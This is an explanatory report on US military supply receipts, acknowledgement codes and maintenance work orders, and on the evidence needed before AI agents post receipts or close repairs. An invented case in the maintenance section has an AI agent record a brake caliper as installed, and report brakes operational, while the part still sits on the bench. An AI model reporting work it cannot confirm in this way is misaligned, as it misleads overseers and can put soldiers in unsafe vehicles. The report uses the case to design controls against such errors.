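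Staff need an accurate list to compare their count with. Without one, they can count 40 crates correctly and still not know whether there should have been 50. *Ukraine Aid Such as Howitzers, Night Vision Goggles Not Properly Tracked* (2023) reports that military staff at an air base in Jasionka, Poland, had trouble accounting for equipment in three of the five Ukraine-bound shipments that inspectors watched. There was no evidence of theft or loss. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) attributed the trouble partly to shippers leaving required information off the manifests. By June 2025, the Army command that receives this cargo had acted to get better access to air cargo manifests, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Movement of Ukraine- and Israel-Bound Equipment Through Aerial Ports*.

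US rules call for a check of every serial number on the most sensitive weapons. This takes a lot of staff, and DoD Office of Inspector General's *Sufficiency of Staffing at Logistics Hubs in Poland for Conducting Inventories* (2023) described a shortage of people at the Polish hubs. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of these weapons in Ukraine with overdue inventories fell from 60 percent in June 2023 to 12 percent in May 2024, partly because Ukrainian forces reported their own counts. Of the weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine, 30 percent had no inventory data in the US database.

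In Israel, by contrast, the share of such weapons for which the DoD had records fell from 69 percent before the war in Gaza to 44 percent by November 2024, according to Defense News (2025). Investigators blamed staffing and changed conditions. A weapon without a current record may still be there, but nobody has recently confirmed it.

People also make mistakes when they count. If the filters come in packs of ten, one careful clerk may record six packs as 6 and another may record them as 60. A count also goes out of date as soon as someone takes a filter off the shelf.

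### What a gate read is worth

No unit can open every box on arrival, so it is useful to work out how much a cheaper signal adds. The following figures are invented. Suppose 90 percent of shipments arrive by their due date. A gate reader detects 95 percent of those that have arrived, and wrongly reports 2 percent of those that have not, for example because their tags came on a different container. For 1,000 shipments on their due dates, the results would be:

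| | Tag read | No tag read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Not arrived | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 857 | 143 | 1,000 |

An agent that posts a receipt for everything on its due date will be wrong 100 times, or 10 percent of the time. If it waits for a read, it will post 857 receipts and be wrong about two. The probability that a shipment has arrived, given a read, is:

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02) = 0.855 / 0.857 ≈ 99.8 percent

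Without a read, the probability is:

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.045 / 0.143 ≈ 31 percent

A missing read is therefore a good reason to look for a shipment, but not to declare it lost. If the agent cancels and reorders all 143 shipments without a read, it will duplicate 45 that have already arrived. If it posts receipts for all of them, 98 of those receipts will be false.

Suppose a clerk then searches the yard and finds nine out of ten of the unread shipments that are there. That is about 40 of the 45, so the clerk misses about five. A shipment that both the reader and the clerk miss then has only about a 4 percent chance of being there. The chance would be higher if the same thing, such as being at the bottom of a stack, hid a container from both.

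All of this depends on the reader working. A reader without power detects nothing, so the chance that an unread shipment has arrived goes back to 90 percent. Poor tag coverage has almost the same effect. If 30 percent of shipments had tags and half of the readers worked, roughly as officials and inspectors reported in 2003, a gate would detect at most about 15 percent of arrivals, and a shipment with no read would still have an 89 percent chance of being there. Before an agent draws a conclusion from a missing read, it needs to check whether the shipment had a tag and whether the reader was picking up other tags that day.

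The 99.8 percent also applies only to the container. If one shipment in 20 contains the wrong item or too few of the right one, a receipt for the full order based only on a gate read would be wrong about 5 percent of the time. A more accurate reader would hardly change this, because nearly all the errors would be in the contents.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The fuel pump could pass some of these checks and fail others. It might reach the gate in a sealed box but be the wrong model, or it might be the right model with a cracked housing. The evidence therefore has to match the specific claim in the entry.

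| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The container is at the gate | A tag read at a working gate reader, a recent tracker position, or a person who has seen the container number | A shipment status or an expected date |
| It holds the right item | An opened box and a part number read from the item itself | A label on the carton, an intact seal or the tag's list of contents |
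| The quantity is right | A count in the correct units, or a precise weight for identical items | One scan of a carton, or a signature for "one pallet" |
| The item is usable | An inspection or test suited to the item | A count or a photograph of the closed box |
| The unit has it | A signature from a named member of the unit who has checked the goods | A carrier's proof of delivery to a distribution point |

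## Deciding who may close a record, and on what evidence

US supply rules already let software post some receipts and managers close some orders when nobody at the receiving end has checked the goods. The Defense Logistics Agency's chapter on acknowledgements has no rules for AI agents, but its rules for ordinary software are a useful starting point because an agent's entries would use the same messages and codes.

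### Receipts made from a "delivered" message

An acknowledgement with code V means that software made the receipt from a status message. The code dates from 2010, and Defense Logistics Agency's *Request for Discrepancy Indicator Code to Identify 527R MRA Generated Based on “Virtual Receipt”* explains why the agency wanted it. After a 2005 round of base closures, DLA was taking over the storerooms at two naval shipyards and three Navy repair centers. Its warehouse system could issue a part to a Navy mechanic but could not post the matching receipt in the Navy's systems, which needed one for their accounts. The two organizations agreed on these steps:

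1. DLA's storeroom issues the part, and its system sends a shipment status. The Navy system stores the message and posts nothing.
2. DLA staff take the part to the mechanic. Their system then sends a status with code PD, which means that they have physically delivered it. At the shipyards, this message includes the badge number of the worker who accepted the part.
3. The Navy system turns the PD message into a receipt and sends DLA an acknowledgement with code V.

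A V receipt therefore depends on a physical delivery, but the mechanic may not yet have examined the part. DLA wanted to distinguish these receipts from ones a customer had posted after looking at the goods. An early draft also applied code V to goods DLA staff had inspected for kind, count and condition before storing them. The office that maintains the message standards questioned this, and DLA excluded those goods. Software still writes their acknowledgements, but without the code, because staff have already checked the goods.

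The Defense Logistics Agency listed the arrangement's drawbacks at the time. Acknowledgements no longer reveal wrong or damaged items, delivery times look shorter than they are, and complaints arrive later. The second step may also have a gap. In one of the 2010 process charts, the storeroom's delivery list closes "upon delivery or system parameters", and closing the list sends the PD message. If those parameters include a time limit, the software could report a delivery that nobody made.

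### Orders closed because nobody answered

The source of supply sends status D9 when it closes an order because the unit has neither acknowledged the shipment nor answered a reminder, as happened with the fuel pump. The Defense Logistics Agency describes the source as "assuming receipt" and treats that as a risk for managers to control. Their software must exclude from these closures every item the federal catalog lists as controlled, such as a rifle. Managers can also set their own risk thresholds, so an office could decide never to assume receipt for orders above a certain price.

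The ordering service writes its own rules for responding to a D9. A unit may send a late acknowledgement, report a discrepancy or dispute the bill. A D9 gives an agent working for the unit good reason to ask someone to look for the goods, but it isn't evidence that they arrived, because the source closed the order without learning anything new about them.

A unit can prevent a D9 by reporting on time that the goods have not arrived. An agent whose job is to stop orders from closing can therefore do so honestly, without claiming that the goods arrived.

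### Acknowledgements written by the central hub

A change dated April 2022 in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Active Approved DLMS Changes* lets DAAS, the message hub, write acknowledgements from receipts. One purpose, according to the Department of Defense's *Images of Receipt Transaction for DAAS and System Generated Materiel Receipt Acknowledgements*, was to help services avoid D9 closures when their own systems could not send acknowledgements. The Air Force reported that one of its systems had already been sending acknowledgements automatically from receipts for more than 20 years.

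A false receipt can reach the accounts when an acknowledgement repeats it. According to ELMS (2026), when a unit ships a fixed capital asset (a long-lived, expensive item) to another unit, an incoming acknowledgement can close the in-transit record without anyone's involvement. The system then generates the entries that take the asset off the sender's books. If an agent at the receiving unit has posted a false receipt, both units' books will be wrong but will agree with each other. The control therefore has to come before the receipt is posted, since every later step may be automatic.

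In comments on the change, DLA told the Department of Defense that its warehouses send the shipper two replies for controlled items, one when the shipping message arrives and another when the goods do. An AI agent could safely send the first reply, because it has received the message.

### Codes for goods that have not arrived

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Receipt Acknowledgement Discrepancy/Information Indicator Codes* (2024) defines code F as a shortage or a partial or total non-receipt, G as goods waiting ashore for a Navy ship, and H as goods still in transit.

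Code G was added because code F replies were closing some orders too soon. The Defense Logistics Agency's *New MRA Discrepancy Indicator Code*, from 2012, describes a high volume of F replies from ships that had not yet returned to port. Their goods were often safe in a processing center, but the replies led the agency to believe that the orders were missing. A G reply keeps the order open, and the source asks again after 45 days. A ship may send G only if it has a status message from the center confirming that the goods are there. It can do so up to six times, which allows up to 315 days for pickup. Performance reports don't count a G reply as a receipt.

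Code H came later, and all the services can use it. For this code, the Defense Logistics Agency cites a change dated April 2016 in its *Change in Timing to Follow-up for Delinquent Materiel Receipt Acknowledgement* (2016). A unit uses H when it has looked into a reminder and found the goods still in transit. The paragraph on H sets a limit of six replies but refers to code G, apparently by mistake, so a programmer should ask whether H has the same limit.

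| Code | Who sends it | What it reports | State of the source's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Receiver's software | A delivery message, with no check by the receiver | Received |
| F | Receiver | Some or all of the goods have not arrived | Not received, and the source may stop waiting |
| G | Navy ship | A center ashore is holding the goods | Open |
| H | Receiver | The goods are still in transit | Open |
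| D9 | Source of supply | No acknowledgement came | Closed |

None of the codes in the 2024 list means "nobody has been able to look". A unit that hasn't been able to look must either use one of those codes and report more than it knows, or send no code and risk a D9.

The chapter on acknowledgements dates from December 2022, and the code list from September 2024 still includes F, G, H and V. The Defense Logistics Agency's *ADC 1524 Quarterly MFR Administrative Updates April 2026* (2026) made small corrections to the manual, such as updating the name of an Air Force organization. Anyone programming an agent should work from the current edition and check that the local software supports the codes, because a code in the manual may have no field on the clerk's screen. In June 2025, for example, DPAS's *Implement ADC 1466 Report Missing PMR Receiving Discrepancy* (2025) requested a change to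 let staff enter a discrepancy code while receiving goods in ELMS.

### A proposed set of permissions

The rest of this section proposes a procedure based on these rules and on the failures in Iraq and in the agent experiments. The procedure is not existing DoD policy for AI agents.

An office should start by listing every entry that its agent's account could write, including entries that nobody intends the agent to make. It can then decide on each one separately:

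| Entry | What the agent may do | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Draft receipt, match to a due-in, or query to a carrier | Write it freely | Nothing |
| New expected delivery date | Post it | A status message, linked to the entry |
| Note that goods have probably arrived | Post it, marked as inferred | The evidence, linked to the note; the due-in stays open |
| Receipt for an ordinary item | Post it | A physical event that the agent cannot create |
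| Receipt for a controlled or mission-critical item | Draft it | A check by a named person, who posts the receipt |
| Acknowledgement of a receipt | Send it | A posted receipt |
| Reply with code G or H | Send it | For G, the center's status message; for H, a recent carrier or tracker report |
| Reply with code F | Draft it | A person who has searched the receiving area |
| Clearing a due-in without a receipt | Draft it | Approval from a person and the finance staff |

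Clerks spend much of their time drafting, matching and chasing, and mistakes in this work do little harm as long as a draft never changes a balance. Every morning, an agent can compare hundreds of overdue due-ins with carrier messages, pull up the old ones and ask the right yard about each.

The federal catalog already has a code that shows whether an item is controlled, so an agent should not decide this for itself. The requisition also has a priority that shows how urgently the unit needs the item. A program can read both fields and send the entry to a person without interpreting anything.

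Before the agent posts a receipt, the supply system should look for a physical event that meets four conditions:

- It comes from a scanner, a sensor or a person's own login, none of which the agent can use.
- It refers to this shipment.
- It happened after the ship date, at a place where the unit receives goods.
- No other receipt has already used it.

The supply system must enforce these conditions by rejecting any receipt without a valid event. Telling the agent to follow them is not enough, because the STOCKTAKE agents often failed to act on their own correct diagnoses. The agent must not be able to register new scanners, edit the scan log, or pass the job to another agent that can.

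A person's confirmation is evidence of a delivery only if that person has seen the goods. If an agent sends a clerk the message "Please confirm that 60 filters arrived" and the clerk types "yes" without leaving the desk, the entry gains a human name but no new evidence. A better request would leave the quantity blank and have the clerk enter the count and the lot number printed on the packs. This matters because receiving software can fill in most of the form. ELMS's *Receiving* describes how warehouse staff can start a receipt from the due-in record, so the item and document number on the finished receipt may match the order whatever is in the box.

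### Three states instead of two

The record should have separate states for "received", "not received" and "awaiting confirmation", because an agent limited to the first two must guess when it has no evidence for either. An order enters "awaiting confirmation" when its expected date passes without a physical event, and stays there until somebody finds the goods or a search fails. The due-in remains open throughout.

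The third state would let an agent list all 143 unread shipments in the gate example for a search without claiming anything about them. The agent should ask for that search early, because the deadline for reporting non-receipt still applies.

The agent should mark its inferences so that readers can tell them from observations. Code V is a precedent for this, but the Defense Logistics Agency authorizes it only for the Navy arrangement, so an agent elsewhere would need a new code or a field in the unit's own system. A useful note on a due-in would be "Probably arrived, from the carrier's delivery notice of April 9." If the agent posted a marked receipt instead, many programs would ignore the mark and count the goods.

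DoD also marks receipts when goods arrive with weak paperwork. According to the Department of Defense's *Establishing Ownership at Time of Receipt for DLA Distribution Centers*, DLA's depots processed $16.1 billion of goods in fiscal year 2022 without the usual advance notice, which also identifies the owner. Under the new rules, staff still post the receipt, using code Y if the goods came with documents and Z if they did not. Staff use the document number to look up which service probably owns the goods, and the services must check afterward that this is correct.

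This is a sensible exception to strict matching. If depots had refused to post those goods until the notices arrived, billions of dollars of stock would have been in the depots but missing from the records. If a clerk has scanned and counted a box that matches no due-in, an agent could likewise post it and flag it for the owner to check. The Marine Corps warned the Department of Defense that staff who rely on transport numbers may create duplicate records, because one number can cover several shipments. An agent relying on those numbers would create duplicates faster than staff do.

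### What the checks cost

The main argument against these checks comes from the Iraq campaigns, where missed receipts seem to have done more damage than false ones. An agent that posted a receipt within a minute of every dock scan would have prevented some of that damage. If each receipt had to wait for a busy clerk, the backlog could return, and soldiers would look for ways around the system.

Some users already find the Army's current system, GCSS-Army, slow. GAO reported in 2021 that property officers in several Army units needed 11 steps to transfer equipment between units in GCSS-Army, compared with two in the older system. An error in any step stopped the transaction. The auditors' interviews do not represent all users, but they show that extra steps slow some of them down. But soldiers also told the auditors that people using the older systems had often skipped steps, such as acknowledging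 receipts, that GCSS-Army did not let them skip.

Part of the answer is to assign clerks to work that produces evidence. Suppose an agent prepares 400 receipts a day and a clerk spends one minute approving each on a screen. That takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Unless the screen shows something the agent didn't have, the clerk can only agree with the agent. In the same time, the clerk could open 40 boxes and count their contents, at ten minutes each. If one box in 20 has the wrong contents, the clerk would find two errors a day on average.

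Human approval is more useful when the decision depends on judgment. GCSS-Army holds each new order as pending until a commander approves it. A commander can often tell from a desk whether the company needs another generator, but nobody can tell from there whether the generator is in the yard.

Simple arithmetic can help to set the evidence threshold for ordinary items. Let *p* be the chance that a receipt is wrong without a further check, *C* the cost of the resulting mistake, and *k* the cost of the check. If the check catches every error and causes no delay, it is worth doing when:

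*p* × *C* > *k*

With *p* at 5 percent and a count that costs $6 of a clerk's time, counting breaks even when a mistake would cost $120. The unit should count anything whose false receipt would cost more than that, and can sample the rest. *C* is the cost of being without the item, which may be far more than its price, so a $4 seal should be counted if a helicopter can't fly without it. The formula treats errors as independent, but an agent with a faulty rule could make the same mistake on every order from one supplier. Sampling a few boxes from each supplier would help reveal that.

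### When the network is down

The Army's record system needs a network connection to work, according to GAO's 2021 report. Soldiers said that mountains, cyberattacks or a nearby enemy could cut them off. They then write transactions down and enter them in the system when they are back online. The Army originally required the system to work offline for at least 48 hours, and ideally 72, but fielded it without that ability because of time and money. It planned to add the ability by 2023 for about $39 million, but the auditors were not sure that it would protect the funding. A unit can check whether its own version works offline by disconnecting a terminal during an exercise.

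An agent at headquarters keeps running when a company in the field goes offline. Suppose the company is offline for three days and receives 12 boxes, which the clerk records in a notebook. The agent sees that 12 due-ins are overdue. If it reorders the goods, it creates duplicate orders like those of 2003. If it posts 12 receipts, they are correct only by luck. The clerk will then enter the same boxes on the fourth day, and the record will show 24 unless the system catches the repeated document numbers.

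The agent should first check when any device at the company last sent data. If every device stopped sending on the same morning, missing scans don't show whether the goods arrived, and the due-ins should stay in "awaiting confirmation". The agent also shouldn't answer a supplier's reminder with code H, because a broken connection doesn't show that a box is still in transit. A person at headquarters may be able to reach the company by radio or telephone and ask whether the goods arrived.

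At the company, handheld scanners should store each scan with the time it happened and send it later. The record then needs both the scan time and the entry time, or three days of deliveries will all appear to have arrived on the fourth morning. If the clerk used paper, the agent can save work by turning a photograph of the page into draft receipts. The clerk should check the drafts against the page before posting them, since the agent can easily misread a handwritten 6 as 60, and keep the page until the two agree.

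### Three orders

A motor pool orders 500 ordinary screws. A clerk scans the carton at the unit's receiving desk, and the system logs the scan under the clerk's name. The AI agent finds the matching due-in (the record of an expected delivery), posts the receipt and marks it "scanned, not counted". The acknowledgement goes out automatically. Nobody opens the box unless it is selected for the day's sample, because a shortage would cost the unit only a few dollars, and someone could get more screws from the next company.

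If the expected date passes with no scan, the agent puts the order in "awaiting confirmation" and asks the clerk to search the receiving area. If the clerk finds the carton, scanning it completes the receipt. If not, the clerk approves a reply with code F, and the unit orders more. If nobody looks, the source may close the order with a D9, but the agent leaves the due-in open and the request on the clerk's list.

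An aviation company is waiting for one rotor part for a grounded helicopter. A scan shows that the carton has reached the hangar. The agent drafts the receipt, tells the parts inspector at once and moves the job to the top of the inspector's queue, but does not post anything. The inspector opens the carton, reads the part and serial numbers from the part itself, examines its condition and papers, and posts the receipt under a personal login.

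Urgency is a reason to do this check sooner. If the agent posted the receipt from the carton scan, the readiness report might show the helicopter waiting only for a mechanic, who would discover a wrong part only when trying to fit it. If the inspector finds the wrong part, the company reports it with code A, which means a discrepancy report will follow, and the helicopter stays on the list of aircraft waiting for parts. If the catalog does not list the part as controlled, the source could close an unacknowledged order with a D9. The manager of such parts could use the local thresholds to prevent that.

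Suppose a depot ships ten rifles to an infantry company. The agent can confirm that the shipping message arrived, match it to the due-in, list the ten serial numbers and tell the armorer when to expect the crate. It has no permission to write a receipt, a non-receipt or a correction for the rifles. Two people open the crate and read the number on each rifle. One scan of the crate's label must not fill in all the serial numbers, as it did for some of the weapons in Ukraine.

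If they find nine, the armorer posts nine as received and reports one missing with code F, and the company starts an investigation the same day. The agent can help by gathering the seal numbers, tracker reports and signatures from the journey.

The armed forces also report receipts, gains and losses of small arms separately from ordinary stock. DPAS's *SA/LW DLMS Changes (ADC 1244)* (2025) describes a plan to replace two of the message types used for this reporting with APIs, which connect programs directly. An agent with access to such an API could change a weapons record without using the receiving screen, so the office needs to block that route as well.

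## Closing maintenance work orders

A truck can stay broken even after the right part reaches the right unit. Units track the remaining work with a work order, which records a fault or a service due on equipment. Someone closes the order when the work is complete. Closing a work order falsely can be more dangerous than posting a false receipt, because a soldier may then drive a truck that is still broken.

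A scanner can record a delivery when the box reaches a known place, but no comparable event confirms a repair. "Brakes repaired" combines several claims about the machine: that a mechanic fitted the right part, that the mechanic fitted it properly, and that the fault is gone. Much of the evidence is hidden once the wheel is back on, and judging it takes training. According to Parker and Cleversley (2021), in *Digital PMCS*, only properly trained operators, mechanics and leaders can verify the accuracy of the Army's routine equipment checks.

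### From fault to closure

The steps below come mainly from the U.S. Army's *Hip-Pocket Guide Two-Level Maintenance*. The rules on symbols and initials come from the Department of the Army's *The Army Maintenance Management System (TAMMS) Users Manual* (2005). That manual is older than GCSS-Army, but the Texas Army National Guard's draft *176th EN BDE Ground Maintenance Standard Operating Procedures* (March 2026) still directs units to follow it.

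1. The operator inspects the truck and records the fault on a worksheet, DA Form 5988-E, with a symbol for its seriousness. An X means that nobody may operate the truck until someone repairs the fault or the commander's representative changes the symbol. A slash marks a lesser fault.
2. The maintenance supervisor checks the worksheet and assigns a mechanic, who confirms the fault.
3. A clerk enters the fault in GCSS-Army and orders the part.
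4. The part arrives and somebody signs for it. Arnett (2025), in *How To*, describes a company that let only platoon leaders and platoon sergeants sign, so that parts went to the right vehicles.
5. The mechanic fits the part and initials the worksheet. Arnett wants a member of the vehicle's crew to be there.
6. The supervisor inspects the repair. For an X fault, the inspector must be a qualified person who did not do the work, and accepts it by writing an initial over the X.
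7. The clerk records the repair and the installed part.

The Army's chart has no separate step for a test. For brakes, one belongs between the fifth and sixth steps.

The clerk's last entry changes the truck's reported readiness at once. The Department of the Army counts equipment by its status at the end of the day, so a truck that becomes fully mission capable at 4 p.m. counts as capable for the whole day. In a company with ten trucks, two of them broken, one false closure raises reported readiness from 80 to 90 percent, enough to meet the Texas Army National Guard brigade's target of 90 percent or higher. The brigade's draft also calls for units to review and resolve all open work orders before each monthly readiness report. The deadline is sensible for checking orders, but it also gives a busy unit a reason to close them early.

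A fault lowers a vehicle's reported readiness only if the technical manual lists it as one that makes the vehicle not mission capable. Other dangerous faults don't change the readiness figure, but they still get an X, which means nobody is allowed to drive the vehicle. An AI agent that reads only the readiness figure could therefore treat that vehicle as available.

### Work signed off but not done

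Soldiers made false maintenance reports long before AI agents could. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), an Army War College study, describes discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Officers often began by denying that they had ever reported anything false, but usually started admitting it after about 20 minutes. For months, one captain had reported 90 percent of the unit's vehicles as ready, knowing that they would all break if ordered to move. In another unit, headquarters wanted reports so early in the week that companies described events that had not happened yet, much as an AI agent does when it posts a receipt on the due date.

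The study is good evidence that officers know this behavior well. It cannot show what share of work orders are false, because Wong and Gerras collected accounts from officers and did not check records against vehicles.

In January 2001 the Marine Corps relieved the commander of its training squadron for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Someone had sent the Navy secretary's office a recording of the commander telling Marines to falsify maintenance records. The Department of Defense's inspector general investigated, and the Corps reprimanded two officers that September. The program was waiting for a decision on full production, so the pressure to falsify records came from a wish to make the aircraft look reliable.

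A more ordinary pressure, according to Wong and Gerras, is that the Army requires more than its units have time to do. They cite a 2002 War College study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the training and administrative tasks required of them before deployment. Officers rarely felt able to report this, because every other company seemed to be reporting 100 percent.

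Those counts concern training, but motor pools face similar pressure. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) quotes a GAO director who lists a lack of trained repair staff, delays and parts shortages among the military's main maintenance problems. Under the Department of the Army manual, if a truck's scheduled service is late by more than 10 percent of the service interval, the truck counts as not mission capable until mechanics complete the service. A sergeant with six services due and time for four can report two trucks as unavailable or sign for all six services, including the two that were not done.

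### Whether an agent relieves the pressure

An agent that fills in forms can remove this pressure or hide it, depending on how much mechanical work there is. Suppose a motor pool has 120 hours of mechanics' time a week, and an agent cuts the time they spend on forms from 25 hours to 5:

| | Repairs and services due | Forms | Total | Hours short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light week, forms by hand | 105 | 25 | 130 | 10 |
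| Light week, with the agent | 105 | 5 | 110 | 0 |
| Heavy week, forms by hand | 140 | 25 | 165 | 45 |
| Heavy week, with the agent | 140 | 5 | 145 | 25 |

In the light week, the agent saves the mechanics enough time to finish all the work, so nobody has a reason to sign for unfinished work. In the heavy week, 25 hours of work still won't get done, but completing the paperwork for it now takes almost no effort. When mechanics filled in the forms by hand, some of that unfinished work would have shown up as blank forms.

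Blank forms are common. Reed (2026), in *Show Me the Data!*, reports that 10,627 of 14,123 Army maintenance workers, or 75 percent, did not enter their hours properly in November 2025. Reed, a brigade maintenance officer, sees this as a failure to use the system. Commanders can at least see when a timesheet is missing. If an agent filled in every timesheet from the work orders, the completion rate would rise to 100 percent, but commanders would know no more than before about how mechanics had spent the week.

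Wong and Gerras also found that the Army adds requirements easily and rarely drops old ones, so headquarters may fill the time an agent saves with requests for more reports. They argue that people find it easier to lie when more steps separate them from the lie, as with a digital signature. An agent that writes "service complete" and leaves a soldier to tap "approve" adds another step. The study is older than such agents, so applying it to them is an inference.

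If the unit asked, the same agent could expose the overload by adding up the hours of work due, comparing them with the hours available, and showing the commander on Monday that 25 hours of services will not get done that week. This helps only if the commander is allowed to report the shortfall. Wong and Gerras recommend that leaders sometimes accept an honest report of 85 percent.

### The Army's AI maintenance pilot

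In October 2026 the Army was piloting Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), a web application that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or laptop. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that it answers repair questions using 200 to 250 digitized technical manuals. Soldiers can also use it to document faults for their supervisors to vet. Nicholaus Saacks said in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance — and maybe more* (2026) that the aim was to "take some of that cognitive and administrative burden off the soldiers".

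Early versions of the software invented many answers, so the developers had it pull its answers directly from the manuals. This should make a mechanic less likely to get the wrong bolt setting, but it does not affect whether the mechanic then fits the part.

AIAM can already fill in part of the record. *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) describes a workflow that takes a soldier through the routine checks and produces an editable DA Form 5988-E. An earlier Army article, *AIAM well underway with capabilities on full display* (Chmielewski, 2026), announced that users would also be able to report readiness to GCSS-Army with a supervisor's approval. Lawrence's October account doesn't mention this feature, so it is unclear whether soldiers have it yet.

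| Entry | What the published accounts describe |
|---|---|
| Inspection worksheet | AIAM produces it, and the soldier can edit it |
| Fault | The soldier documents it in AIAM, and a supervisor vets it |
| Completed fix | The soldier documents it in AIAM |
| Parts order | A clerk sees the combined requests in AIAM and orders through GCSS-Army |
| Readiness report | Announced for AIAM, with a supervisor's approval |
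| Closure of a work order | Not described |

A supervisor's approval protects the record better against a false fault than against a false repair. If AIAM helps a soldier report a brake fault that does not exist, the mechanic will inspect the truck and find nothing wrong. But if it helps a soldier document a brake repair that did not happen, the supervisor's inspection is the last check before the truck goes back on the road, and a supervisor who approves the repair without leaving the office skips that check.

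According to Chmielewski (2026), in *CECOM ILSC brings its AI innovation to Soldiers and stakeholders*, AIAM also logs each item's maintenance history. Supervisors can view this history, and AIAM uses it to predict future repairs. If the log shows that a soldier opened the instructions for changing a brake part, that is evidence that the soldier read them, but it doesn't show that the soldier changed the part. Logging a repair that never happened would also distort the predictions, because the old part would seem to be a new one that had worn out early.

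### Evidence that can support closure

A serial number can tie a repair to one particular part. The mechanic scans the old part as it comes off, the new part as it goes on, and the truck's data plate. These scans don't prove that the repair was done, because a mechanic could scan the new part while it is still on the bench. The old part is harder to fake. Units must return broken parts that the Army can rebuild, and Arnett notes that they get credit for doing so. A finished repair should therefore produce an old part for the clerk to turn in. If there isn't one, either someone lost it or the repair wasn't done. Brake pads and other small items often have no serial number, so an inspector has to look at the part.

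Some electronic torque wrenches record when and how hard the mechanic tightened each bolt. This is good evidence that someone tightened those bolts, but the readings would be the same if the mechanic had put the old part back. The record also needs a link to the truck, such as a scan of its data plate just before the work.

Sensors on a vehicle can show that a warning has stopped, but a person with the right tool can clear a stored warning without fixing anything. A reading taken after a drive is therefore better evidence of a repair than one taken in the workshop. Many older vehicles don't have suitable sensors.

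A functional test comes closest to what the driver needs to know. To test brakes, a tester drives the truck at a set speed, stops, measures the stopping distance and notes whether the truck pulls to one side. Worn brakes can still pass on a dry road, so a good result doesn't prove that anyone fitted a new part. A road test should also add mileage, so if the odometer reads the same as before the repair, the truck can't have gone far.

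An independent inspector can check several of these claims at once, but only while the repaired parts are visible. With the wheel off, the inspector can see the new brake part, its number and its bolts. Once the wheel is back on, it may hide them.

### A brake part left on the bench

Suppose a truck pulls to the left when it brakes. On Monday the driver marks the fault with an X. A mechanic finds that the right front caliper, the clamp that presses the brake pads against the disc, has seized. The mechanic puts the wheel back on so the truck can leave the workshop, and the clerk orders a caliper.

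The caliper arrives on Thursday morning. The clerk opens the box, checks the part number and posts the receipt. The mechanic signs for the caliper and puts it on the bench, then has to leave for guard duty.

The mechanic has had the replacement brake caliper for five hours, and the job normally takes two, so an AI agent with permission to update work orders records the caliper as installed. It writes "caliper replaced, brakes operational" and sends the order to the supervisor with 19 others. At 4 p.m. the supervisor approves all 20 from the office, and the agent closes them. The truck now counts as capable for all of Thursday, and a driver can take it out on Friday.

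This case is invented, and no published account describes AIAM closing an order this way. The supply entries in it are all true, because the caliper arrived, the clerk checked it, and the mechanic signed for it.

| Check | Result | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the receipt to the order | Right part, right quantity | No |
| List parts received but not installed | The caliper is not on the list | No |
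| Ask the supervisor to approve on a screen | The supervisor sees only the agent's text | No |
| Check the mechanic's timesheet | No hours on this job | Only if the unit keeps good timesheets |
| Look for the old caliper at turn-in | There isn't one | Yes, but perhaps days later |
| Test the brakes | The truck still pulls to the left | Yes |
| Inspect the truck with the wheel off | The old caliper is still there | Yes |

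The Department of the Army manual's standard list of parts received but not installed fails here because the agent closed the order and also filled in the installation entry. The list would have caught an agent that closed the order but left that entry blank.

Of the checks in the table, only the inspection and the brake test reliably catch the error before Friday's drive, so the record system should keep an order for an X fault open until both are complete. The inspector scans the truck's data plate and the fitted caliper, and the tester enters the result. As with receipts, each works under a personal login that the agent cannot use. Until both checks are complete, the order should read "part issued, repair not confirmed", and the truck should stay on the list of vehicles that are not mission capable. Requiring both also protects against a hurried inspector who scans the caliper while it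 is still on the bench, because the truck would still fail the brake test.

If the inspection and test take 15 minutes per order, doing them for all 20 orders would take five hours of a trained person's time. Using the Army's symbols to limit the full checks to X faults would cut this to one hour if only four of the 20 orders had such faults. A supervisor's quick look is enough for a lesser fault, such as a torn seat cover.

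When a commander needs a truck that has been repaired but no inspector is free, the manual already lets the unit use it without falsely closing the work order. After making sure that the crew will not be in danger, the commander or a representative can change the X to a circled X, which allows limited operation, usually for a single trip. The X returns when the trip is over. The work order stays open, and if the fault counts against readiness, the truck is still reported as not mission capable.

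## Finding and correcting false entries

A false entry that passes the checks made when it is posted stays in the record until somebody finds it. US supply rules include alerts for goods that never arrive, but only a missing acknowledgement triggers them. A false receipt leads to an acknowledgement, so it doesn't trigger an alert.

### The alarms in the receipt rules

The Defense Logistics Agency gives a unit five business days after goods arrive to send a materiel receipt acknowledgement. If the goods have not arrived, the unit must report this a fixed number of days after the shipper released them to a carrier. If no message comes, the supplier's manager follows up five days later, and the unit has 10 days to reply.

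| Shipment | Unit reports non-receipt | Manager follows up | Reply due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the continental United States | Day 12 | Day 17 | Day 27 |
| Overseas, faster categories | Day 29 | Day 34 | Day 44 |
| Overseas, surface cargo | Day 76 | Day 81 | Day 91 |

After the last date, the manager may close the order with status D9, unless the item is controlled.

The Defense Logistics Agency set these limits in 2016, based on the slowest delivery standard in any overseas region. For surface cargo, this was 76 days, the standard for US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The slowest standard was 44 days in the Pacific and 29 in Latin America. A unit in the Pacific could therefore wait a month past its own standard before it had to report a missing crate. An AI agent that watches due-ins could ask the carrier about the crate on day 45.

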